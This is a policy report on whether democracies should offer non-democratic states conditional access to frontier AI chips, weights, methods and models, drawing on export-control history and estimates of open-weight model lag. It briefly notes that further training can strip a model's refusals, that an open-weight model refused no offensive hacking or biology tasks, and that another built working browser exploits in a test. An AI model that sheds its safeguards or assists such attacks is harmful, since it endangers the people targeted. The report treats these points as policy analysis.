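# Conditional access for non-democratic states to frontier AI research, and what arms control and shared science teach about it

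## What conditional access means and who would offer it

In July 2026 the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) receive advanced AI chips without an export licence. Most companies there, including state-owned ones, still need a licence under the rule (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

This is an example of conditional access, in which a supplier lets a recipient use, study or host part of a technology on stated terms and withdraws permission if the recipient breaks them. The technology in this report is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Some officials, company heads and researchers want democracies to pool that research, along with the chips it runs on and the rules for keeping it safe. Such an alliance would have to decide what,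 if anything, to offer the states outside it, where most of the world's people live. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's population in the autocracies.

The main worry about offering access is leakage, which happens when a state given access for one purpose, such as running hospital software, also gains a sensitive capability. A sensitive capability is any knowledge, model or hardware that would give its holder a military, cyber, biological or repressive power it lacks. The same item can therefore be sensitive for one state but not for another that already has it.

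### What frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI consists of chips, data, training methods, weights, people and test results, which a government can provide or withhold separately. These differ a good deal in how easily a recipient can copy them and whether the supplier can get them back.

Chips, the physical part, supply the processing power (compute) that developers need to train and run a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A buyer cannot copy a chip like a file. The supplier can refuse the next shipment and can, in principle, locate and reclaim chips already delivered. But smugglers can get around these controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate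 that they took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Even chips that nobody can recover lose their relative value quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, a state that holds 5% of it and gets no more chips will hold 2% after one year and less than 1% after two. The state can still run everything it could before, so cutting off its supply does more to keep it from training the next generation of models than to stop it from using the last one.

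Data means the text, code, images and records of human work that a model learns from. It is easy to copy, and a supplier cannot get it back. Much of it is public, but the skill to select and clean it is scarce. That skill overlaps with training methods, which include the design of the model, the order of the training stages, and the many techniques that keep a run on thousands of chips from failing. Some of these methods are in published papers, some are in private code, and a fair number are only in engineers' heads. A supplier cannot take back a method once the recipient understands it.

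Methods are an important part of access, alongside chips. Stanford HAI reports that a small model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (another word for weights), which its developers achieved by pruning, deduplicating and curating data. The larger model may well be better on other benchmarks or at things that nobody measured. But the result suggests that a state short of chips could gain a lot from know-how, so an alliance that guards its chips while its methods circulate freely may be protecting the wrong thing, or at least only part of what it needs to protect.

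Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's answers, and the final weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its maker's help. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so the file's size doesn't make it difficult to copy or steal.

A supplier cannot recall a copied set of weights, however good the contract is. An inspector who removes a chip knows that the holder no longer has it, but no inspection can prove that a holder who deletes a file has kept no other copy. The model also runs without any contact with the maker's computers, so the maker cannot switch it off. The maker's restrictions do not last long in hostile hands either, because a model's habit of refusing to help with weapons comes from its weights, and further training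 can remove it. The copy does become dated as newer models overtake it, which somewhat eases the worry that a rival will take the lead in AI, but it keeps any dangerous ability it already had.

People can usually work for only one laboratory at a time, and an alliance can end a visit or refuse a visa, but visitors take home what they have learned. Test results, the last part, are records of what a model can do and where it fails, including whether its safety training holds when testers try to defeat it. They are as easy to copy as data. Most give a recipient very little power, but a record of exactly how testers got a model to design a toxin could be dangerous.

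A model's maker can also let others use it without handing over any of these parts. The maker keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests and get answers over a network. The maker can end this access at any moment but cannot take back the answers it has already given. With enough of them, a user can train another model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

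The supplier's power to withdraw access depends mostly on whether the recipient will keep needing something from it. Chips and network access create that kind of dependence. The supplier hands over a file, a method or a test result only once, so the recipient has to meet any conditions beforehand.

### Which states are non-democratic

A non-democratic state is one whose people cannot remove its rulers through free and fair elections. The *Democracy Report*, from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, has the most suitable index for applying this definition to actual countries, because it sorts states by how their rulers get and keep power. In the report, Nord and colleagues distinguish four types of regime. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but with too little freedom of expression and association,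 or too much interference, for them to be free and fair. An electoral democracy meets that standard, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law. Closed and electoral autocracies both count as non-democratic.

*Countries and Territories*, published by the American organisation Freedom House, is a second assessment. It scores political rights and civil liberties on a scale that runs up to 100, and its 2026 scores are based on events in 2025.

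| State | V-Dem regime type, end of 2025 | Freedom House score, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free |

V-Dem flags 21 countries as so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, but none of these six is among them. Singapore is still the hardest of the six to classify, because Freedom House puts it in the same middle band as India, which scores 62. V-Dem classes both as electoral autocracies, so an alliance that admitted only V-Dem's democracies would also exclude India, the world's most populous country.

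Many of the proposals call for an alliance of liberal democracies, but in 2025 the United States lost that status in V-Dem's classification for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral democracy, along with the United Kingdom and Canada, though it notes that all three might belong in the higher category. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, with a score of 81. A strict reading of "liberal democracies" would therefore exclude the country with most of the chips, so "democracies" is the more workable word. Writing an index directly into an agreement is also risky, since a member's status could change every time the index comes out.

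### Partners, rivals and individual scientists

An alliance cannot tell from regime type which states it can work with. China and the UAE are both closed autocracies, and Saudi Arabia has the same Freedom House score as China, but these states differ in their relation to the alliance. A partner state is a non-democratic state that cooperates with the alliance on security. The UAE is the clearest example. The United States designated it a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and, according to the Federal Register, keeps an export control officer there. A rival state is a non-democratic state that competes with the alliance both militarily and in AI. China is the main example. Russia is also a military rival but a much weaker one in AI.

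Goods and companies cross borders, so restricting exports by destination country is not enough. Export rules therefore also apply to the end user, the organisation that finally uses the exported item. American guidance of May 2026, as summarised by the legal news service Mondaq, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are bound for Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE.

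Access for a state also differs from access for a scientist who is its citizen. Refusing to send a model to the Chinese government has different drawbacks, and a different chance of leakage, from refusing a Chinese doctoral student a place in a Toronto laboratory. American law partly joins the two decisions by treating the showing of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The July rule for the UAE covers some deemed exports to Emirati nationals as well as shipments of goods. There is a good reason to join the two, since an authoritarian government can put pressure on its citizens abroad or on their families at home. But the law treats every citizen as a channel to the state, which is probably wrong for most scientists.

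### Who could make the offer

No alliance yet pools frontier research in the way that its advocates want, and the UAE's terms came from Washington alone. The candidates are a mixture of plans and existing arrangements:

- Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and then share the benefits with states that support its aims.
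- Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that already exists, deals with the supply chain behind AI and has admitted Gulf monarchies.
- Chips for Peace, a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, would exchange access to chips and to the benefits of AI for limits on dangerous development.
- Several authors have proposed a multinational laboratory, in which member states would do frontier research jointly.
- Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want democracies to build AI infrastructure together, and think they have only a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

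What any of these could offer depends on who has the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that as of 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports from the same study that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

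China's share is about 18% by number of chips, as 何 notes, but many of those chips are weak. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Measured against Stanford's world total, the median would add about four percentage points, which accounts for most of the gap between 5% and 10%, though the methods differ and the match may be partly luck. Chinese factories are unlikely to raise China's share much soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

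The public numbers for the Gulf are mostly announcements. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned data centres drawing 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. The American and Chinese shares of the world's compute leave roughly 18% for everyone else, including Europe and Japan, so none of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Qatar or Singapore can have a large share today. The Gulf states do have energy and capital. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy regard the American lead as fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States, and this gives the Gulf states something to bargain with.

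Governments own little of what an alliance would offer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In most cases, an alliance would be permitting or forbidding a sale that a company wants to make, and it should expect the company to want a say in the conditions.

Anyone designing or judging such an offer faces roughly the following decisions. The order is not strict, because a form of access that nobody can check or end may not be worth offering.

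1. Whether to offer any access, given what the outside state would otherwise build, buy or steal.
2. Which states qualify, and whether their regime, their conduct or their usefulness decides it.
3. What the recipient gives in return, such as limits on its own AI work.
4. Which form the access takes: research findings, safety methods, a place in a joint laboratory, use of models over a network, or chips on the recipient's own soil.
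5. How to check that the recipient keeps the terms. The general word is verification, any method by which one party checks another's claim that it is keeping an agreement. Safeguards, a term from the nuclear trade, are narrower: inspection and accounting that show whether someone has diverted material or equipment from the peaceful use for which the supplier provided it.
6. What to do about a breach, and how to end the access when the recipient would rather keep it.

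## Deciding whether to offer any access

Between 14 May and 13 June 2026, Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, and Amodei's critic Jordan Ryan published different answers to whether democracies should offer outsiders any frontier AI. Anthropic wanted democracies to deny it to China and build up a lead. Amodei wanted them to start among themselves and then admit other states that accept their standards. Ryan wanted institutions that include rivals from the beginning. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind, which is a good reason to check its and Amodei's premises, but not to reject them.

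### Deny access and build a lead

The case for denial is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for that year. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI will soon shift the military balance. It will also let a government repress its people without needing large numbers of willing police and censors.
2. Compute is the most important input, and China cannot make enough of it. One analysis expects Huawei's output, already tiny next to Nvidia's, to halve relative to it in 2027.
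3. Chinese laboratories have kept up anyway, because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models.
4. If the United States and its allies close those routes now, they could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.
5. The lead would then feed itself, since a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, find better training methods and use its own models to build the next ones.
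6. A large lead is also good for safety. Companies in a close race are tempted to skip tests, and the United States has more influence over Chinese safety practice when it is far ahead.

Anthropic wants to deny frontier AI to China, not to every non-democratic state. It wants the US government to promote exports of American chips and models around the world, partly to keep Huawei and Alibaba from building poorer countries' data centres. It also supports talks with Chinese safety experts. Someone who accepts all six premises of its argument therefore still has to decide what to offer the UAE and most other autocracies.

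The last premise is the weakest. Anthropic gives no example of a large lead bringing a rival to accept limits, and a government that is 24 months behind may well decide that it has to catch up before it can safely agree to anything. The third and fourth premises are also in some tension. If Chinese laboratories have got round the controls for years, an alliance that plans on a 24-month lead is relying on better enforcement than anyone has yet achieved. Anthropic's answer is tighter rules and bigger enforcement budgets, which might work, though this is only a forecast.

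### Start with democracies, then admit others

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, starts from similar premises about power. He thinks AI is likely to become the main source of military and economic strength, and that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he draws a more inclusive conclusion. Democracies should form a coalition and keep making it more attractive to be inside and less attractive to be outside. It would have six operating goals:

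- Members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards.
- They spread the benefits of AI, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines.
- They defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI, and together make sure that they have enough drones, cyber defences and classified compute.
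- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.
- They support each other's economies if AI destroys a lot of jobs.

The coalition would begin with democracies. Most importantly for non-democratic states, it would then gradually welcome countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

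This is formally a test of conduct, so a monarchy could pass it, but the fifth goal makes that difficult in practice. The safeguards Amodei has in mind include autonomous weapons that answer to courts and legislatures, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, an end to government purchases of commercial data for mass surveillance, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. A ruler could accept the ban on using weapons at home. It would be harder to accept a court that can switch off the ruler's own drones, because the court would have to be independent of the ruler, and a state with independent courts has already moved some way from autocracy.

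However, an alliance could pursue some of the six goals with a state without pursuing them all. It could coordinate biosecurity rules or drug approvals with a state that fails the repression condition, and little of military value would leak. Sharing chip-making equipment or military AI with the same state would be far riskier.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the plan as a way for like-minded democracies to wall themselves off. That description is fair, but it isn't much of an argument against the plan. A better objection is that the coalition's appeal depends on how much governments lose by staying outside it. A government that can download a free model only a few months behind the best has less reason to rewrite its surveillance laws. Amodei could reply, correctly, that nobody can download a chip or a defence guarantee, but then the coalition's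 bargaining power lies mostly in chips and defence guarantees, which are the riskiest things to share.

### Include rivals from the start

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but rejects his remedy of a closed coalition. A pathogen designed with a model's help will infect people whichever side their government is on, and an AI system that escapes control will not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan argues that managing such risks takes verification wherever the dangerous work happens, including in places the coalition doesn't trust. It also takes legitimacy, which requires that the states expected to obey the rules had some part in writing them. A closed coalition has trouble achieving either. He adds that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, although weak hospitals and cyber defences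 leave many of them among the most exposed.

His model is the nuclear age, which produced a treaty and an inspectorate for rivals as well as friends. He proposes that:

- the United Nations General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability;
- the most exposed states have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting;
- designers of verification borrow from arms control, so that it works when the parties distrust each other;
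- a body broader than any one coalition have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

The best counter-argument comes from Ryan's own example. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it seems more damaging than that, because the United States is a democracy and the country whose participation an AI institution would need most. For an inspector, AI is also closer to biology than to uranium, since model weights, like bacteria, can multiply from a single hidden copy, and starting early does not solve this.

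None of Ryan's four steps would give a rival chips, weights or training methods. An alliance could tighten its controls on China, as Anthropic wants, and take part in a General Assembly process in the same year. Anthropic and Ryan disagree mainly about the order. Anthropic expects talks to go best once the lead is large, while Ryan wants the rules in place before the next major advance.

### How long a lead lasts

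Most public estimates of the gap compare closed models, which users can access only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight models are a useful comparison because once a model's weights are public, every state has its capabilities, whatever an alliance decides.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The gap at release was 71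 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so there is no obvious trend.

The gap in hacking ability is longer. Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a cybersecurity index from Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

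Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap was roughly the same in December, though both open and closed models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

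Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about 8 months behind, but it looked about 2 months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported. *How far behind are open models?* describes a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figures are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

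The leading American companies have stayed ahead for more than two years, but on all of these estimates their lead on any particular capability has lasted between two and ten months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and even the low end of that range is longer than any of the estimates.

### Whether exclusion slows the excluded

China has a small share of the world's AI compute, yet it is only months behind the United States. One explanation is that exclusion hardly works, because Chinese engineers have learned to do more with less. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Anthropic's explanation is that exclusion works but has many gaps. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs on American chips in South-East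 Asia, which American law did not prevent in May 2026. Closing these gaps would lengthen the American lead considerably if Anthropic is right, but less if efficiency is the main reason China is so close.

Statements from interested parties don't settle how much exclusion slows China. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who blame export controls for their shortage of compute, but companies that want more chips have a motive to say so. Anthropic also notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, and they have an obvious motive too. It is also unclear whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is narrowing. AISI measured a narrowing gap in hacking ability up to July, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the overall gap may be widening, because American companies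 now use AI to speed up work on their next models. Exclusion most likely slows China by some months, and nobody has shown that it could do so by two years.

Excluding states that don't build frontier models mostly changes who supplies their AI. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, much of the developing world adopts cheap Chinese models running in Chinese-built data centres, which gives Beijing influence there. Refusing such a state access may leave it with slightly worse AI and closer ties to China.

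### Whether access buys restraint

Amodei's coalition depends on states limiting themselves in return for something. There is little evidence on this from AI so far. In the nearest case, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing safety and apparently getting nothing in return. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay in this way. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

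GLM-5.3's weights were public by October, and screening on Z.ai's servers does not cover copies run elsewhere. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

A Chinese company will sometimes wait a few weeks or months for its own reasons. But an alliance that wanted it never to publish such weights would have to offer something the company or Beijing values more than the customers and standing that open release brings.

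### Whether shared dangers need shared rules

Open weights are good evidence for Ryan's claim that borders don't contain the risk, because rules that bind only the alliance's own companies can't change what outside developers such as Moonshot publish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's model was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, as Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the Commerce Department.

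An alliance can also protect itself by preparing its defences, which doesn't require shared rules or China's agreement. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On Uren's reading, the agencies think nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them, so organisations should prepare. AISI likewise treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up.

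Preparation works less well against disease. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender. So the case for rules that include China is probably strongest for models that could help someone make a pathogen. Even for these models, the rules would cover what Chinese companies train and publish, and China could agree to them without receiving any sensitive capability in return.

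### A break-even test

Some simple arithmetic helps to show which of these disputes matter most to the decision. Let *q* be the chance that access leaks a sensitive capability, *g* the number of months until the state would have had it anyway, *L* the harm from each month of earlier possession, and *B* the benefit of cooperating. A leak does harm of *g* × *L* and happens with probability *q*, so the alliance should offer access if

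*B* > *q* × *g* × *L*

With *L* set to 1, *B* is measured in months of harm. The table shows the smallest benefit that would justify an offer, for three gaps and three chances of a leak. The chances are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Gap | Basis for the gap | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | General ability, Raschka | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 months | Hacking ability, Barry | 0.33 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
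| 24 months | The most that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 12 |

With a one-in-five chance of a leak, cooperation has to be worth eight times as much when the gap is 24 months as when it is 3. Anthropic claims that engagement goes best from a large lead. A large lead may make the rival keener to bargain, but it also makes every leak more harmful, so the claim is true only if the value of the rival's concessions rises faster than the harm. Security matters as much as the gap does. Cutting the chance of a leak from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the threshold at 24 months to 1.2, slightly below today's threshold for hacking ability.

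However, a short gap also reduces what the recipient will concede. A state that expects to have something in three months anyway won't give up much to get it now. Suppose its concessions are worth *b* for each month it saves. Then *B* equals *b* × *g*, the gap cancels out from both sides, and the rule becomes *b* > *q* × *L*. In that case, the long argument over how far behind China is would hardly affect the decision. This assumes that the thing on offer and the thing that might leak have the same gap, which often won't be true. An alliance should look for offers where the first gap is long and the second is short. For example, a state might want medical software that it would otherwise wait years for, while the leak to worry about is a hacking ability that will be public by summer.

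The numbers also depend on what is offered and to which state. The gap for chip-making equipment, which Chinese firms have struggled to copy, is much longer than the gap for any model. A partner state would probably do less harm than a rival with the same capability. If it did a quarter as much harm, the threshold of 1.3 would fall to about 0.3, unless the partner passed the capability on to the rival.

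The test has at least three weaknesses. It relies on public releases, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected partners in April 2026, and The Decoder dates the first public model of that class to June. If a leak exposed a model two months before its public release, the threshold at *q* = 0.2 would rise by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.0. Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models private, so the gap may be smaller than their published weights suggest.

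The simple version also assumes that every month is equally harmful and that the harm stops once the state would have caught up. If a stolen capability helps to build the next one, neither assumption holds. Suppose the harm is 1 in the first month and grows by 5% a month. At *q* = 0.2, the threshold for a 3-month gap rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, but for a 24-month gap it rises from 4.8 to 8.9. The simple version is good enough for short gaps but sets the threshold much too low for long ones.

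Repression needs a separate term because it can happen without a leak. A government with legitimate access to a model for sorting tax records can also use it to sort dissidents, and its own citizens bear the harm, which Amodei fears could become permanent. If *R* is the harm that the recipient does with exactly what the alliance agreed to give it, the condition becomes *B* > *q* × *g* × *L* + *R*. Better security lowers *q* but not *R*, which depends on who the recipient is and how it already treats its own people.

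## Choosing which states qualify

An alliance could choose recipients by their form of government, by how they treat their own people, by how well they guard technology, or by what they can contribute. The last three tests correspond roughly to terms in the break-even rule, *B* > *q* × *g* × *L* + *R*. A state that can contribute more raises *B*, one that guards technology well lowers *q*, and one that treats its people decently lowers *R*. Form of government isn't in the rule, so it matters only as far as it predicts the rule's terms.

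### Four entry tests

Form of government is the easiest test to apply, since V-Dem and Freedom House publish ratings every year. It is also hard to fake, because a ruler can release a few prisoners before a summit more easily than he can hold a free election and accept defeat. However, it is a poor guide to whether a state will leak technology. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines and control systems suited to making quieter submarine propellers. Both countries were democracies and members of the Western embargo body that was supposed to prevent such sales. An alliance using this test would have admitted them, while V-Dem's classification would exclude India and Singapore.

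Conduct at home means whom a government jails, whom it watches and what it uses software for. This test could let in a fairly mild monarchy and keep out an elected government that persecutes a minority. Evidence is hard to get, however. Outsiders can roughly count political prisoners, but they can't see whether an interior ministry has linked its phone records to its face-recognition cameras. A government can also behave well only until it receives the chips.

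Reliability in guarding technology covers a state's export laws, its willingness to prosecute smugglers, the security of its data centres and its companies' ties to a rival. A supplier can check much of this by inspection. But a police state might meet this standard well, because monitoring everyone's messages helps it catch thieves. An alliance that considered only reliability could therefore end up equipping a dictatorship.

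A state can be useful for its energy, capital, minerals, factories or well-placed port. Its usefulness doesn't show how risky it is to admit, and officials can stretch the term to fit almost any state they want to let in. Admitting states for their usefulness also makes them harder to expel, since the alliance will have come to depend on what they provide.

None of the four tests measures *L*, the harm from each month of earlier possession. That harm depends mostly on whether the state would use the capability against the alliance. An alliance therefore has to ask separately whether an applicant is a rival, which was almost the only question the oldest export-control club asked.

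### How export-control clubs choose

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) began work in Paris in 1950 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China as well. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and later Australia. Membership depended on being on the American side, so Portugal belonged while it was a dictatorship, and Greece stayed in under its military junta.

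COCOM had no treaty, and any member could veto another's request for an exception to the embargo. This worked because the members broadly agreed on which states to embargo, although they quarrelled constantly about how much to restrict. In 1985 they eased the rules for China because it had become a useful counterweight to Moscow, and in 1992 they took Hungary off the list of targets after it had shown some reliability by setting up its own export controls.

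COCOM closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with Russia as a founding member and no named target. China has never joined. The 42 members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian items with military uses), but each decides for itself what to export. An applicant should make or export such goods, run effective export controls and follow the main non-proliferation agreements, but it does not have to be a democracy.

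The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists by consensus, which gives every member, including Russia, a veto. Russia blocked many updates after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so in 2024 the United States and several partners began adopting matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools outside the arrangement.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a more encouraging example of including rivals. Seven states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, including Russia and, since 2004, China. Applicants need to be able to supply nuclear goods, have legal controls on their exports, and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent. Washington and Moscow could cooperate on this during the Cold War because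 both already had the bomb and neither wanted many more states to get it.

Even so, membership has given China some room to serve its own interests. It has opposed India's application since 2016 on the ground that India hasn't signed the treaty. That is a real criterion, but also a convenient one given the two countries' rivalry. Meanwhile, China has sold more reactors to Pakistan, which hasn't signed the treaty either, arguing that an agreement from before 2004 covers them.

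Admitting a rival to a group is probably tolerable if the group restricts something both sides fear and gives the rival nothing it lacks. By this reasoning, China could join a body that sets limits on models able to design pathogens. The nuclear precedent offers much less support for admitting China to a group that pools chips or model weights, because admitting a member means giving it access to them.

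### Country groups and their footnotes

The United States makes its own decisions about what to sell to members of these clubs. Its export regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and exemptions from licensing depend on the group. Group A starts from the clubs' membership lists, but footnotes remove some members. The column for Wassenaar omits Russia and has long omitted Malta and Ukraine, while the column for the Nuclear Suppliers Group omits China. Group D lists countries that raise particular concerns, such as nuclear, missile or chemical weapons. A country can appear in both groups, as Israel does.

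The United States also favours some states that a club has not admitted. India has been in A:5, the subgroup with the widest exemptions, since 2018, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group has never admitted it. Singapore belongs to neither the Nuclear Suppliers Group nor Wassenaar, but is in A:6, one step below India. The July 2026 rule also moved the UAE to a more favourable group.

This arrangement lets a government write rules with Russia or China and still refuse to sell to them. An AI alliance could copy it by keeping separate lists of the states that help set standards and the states that receive technology. The footnotes would be the hard part, because Washington writes its own and can change them when it likes, while an alliance's members would have to agree, probably in public, on which of their partners they don't trust.

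### Pax Silica and the "coalition of capabilities"

Pax Silica, the AI supply chain group that the United States started in December 2025, has no comparable system for sorting its members. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists seven signers on 12 December: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some accounts also count the UAE, which attended the summit but had not yet signed.

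Qatar signed the Pax Silica agreement on 12 January 2026, and the UAE did so within days. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the group a "coalition of capabilities" whose membership depends on each country's industrial strengths and companies. In a talk at the Hudson Institute about two weeks later, Helberg spoke of "capable partners" and looked forward to admitting India. He was applying only the usefulness test. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the UAE's contribution as the available cash in its sovereign wealth funds, and Singapore's as financial and logistics services.

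The test soon became easier to pass. The Elcano Royal Institute's analysis of the original membership attributed the absence of India and several South-East Asian countries to their lack of frontier capability at any critical stage of chip production. India signed in February, and Kazakhstan, El Salvador and Paraguay had signed by the end of June. They may well have minerals, power or land to offer, but "capability" had clearly come to mean more than frontier capability in chip production.

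Signing the Pax Silica Declaration obliges a state to do very little. In the official text the signers "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and it sets no condition on democracy or human rights. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, describes it as non-binding. The closest it comes to promising access is that the signers "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They don't define a trusted partner, waive any licence or mention a quantity of chips. The UAE's licence-free chips came six months later, through a separate American regulation. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) also describes a channel between the two governments, the AI Acceleration Partnership.

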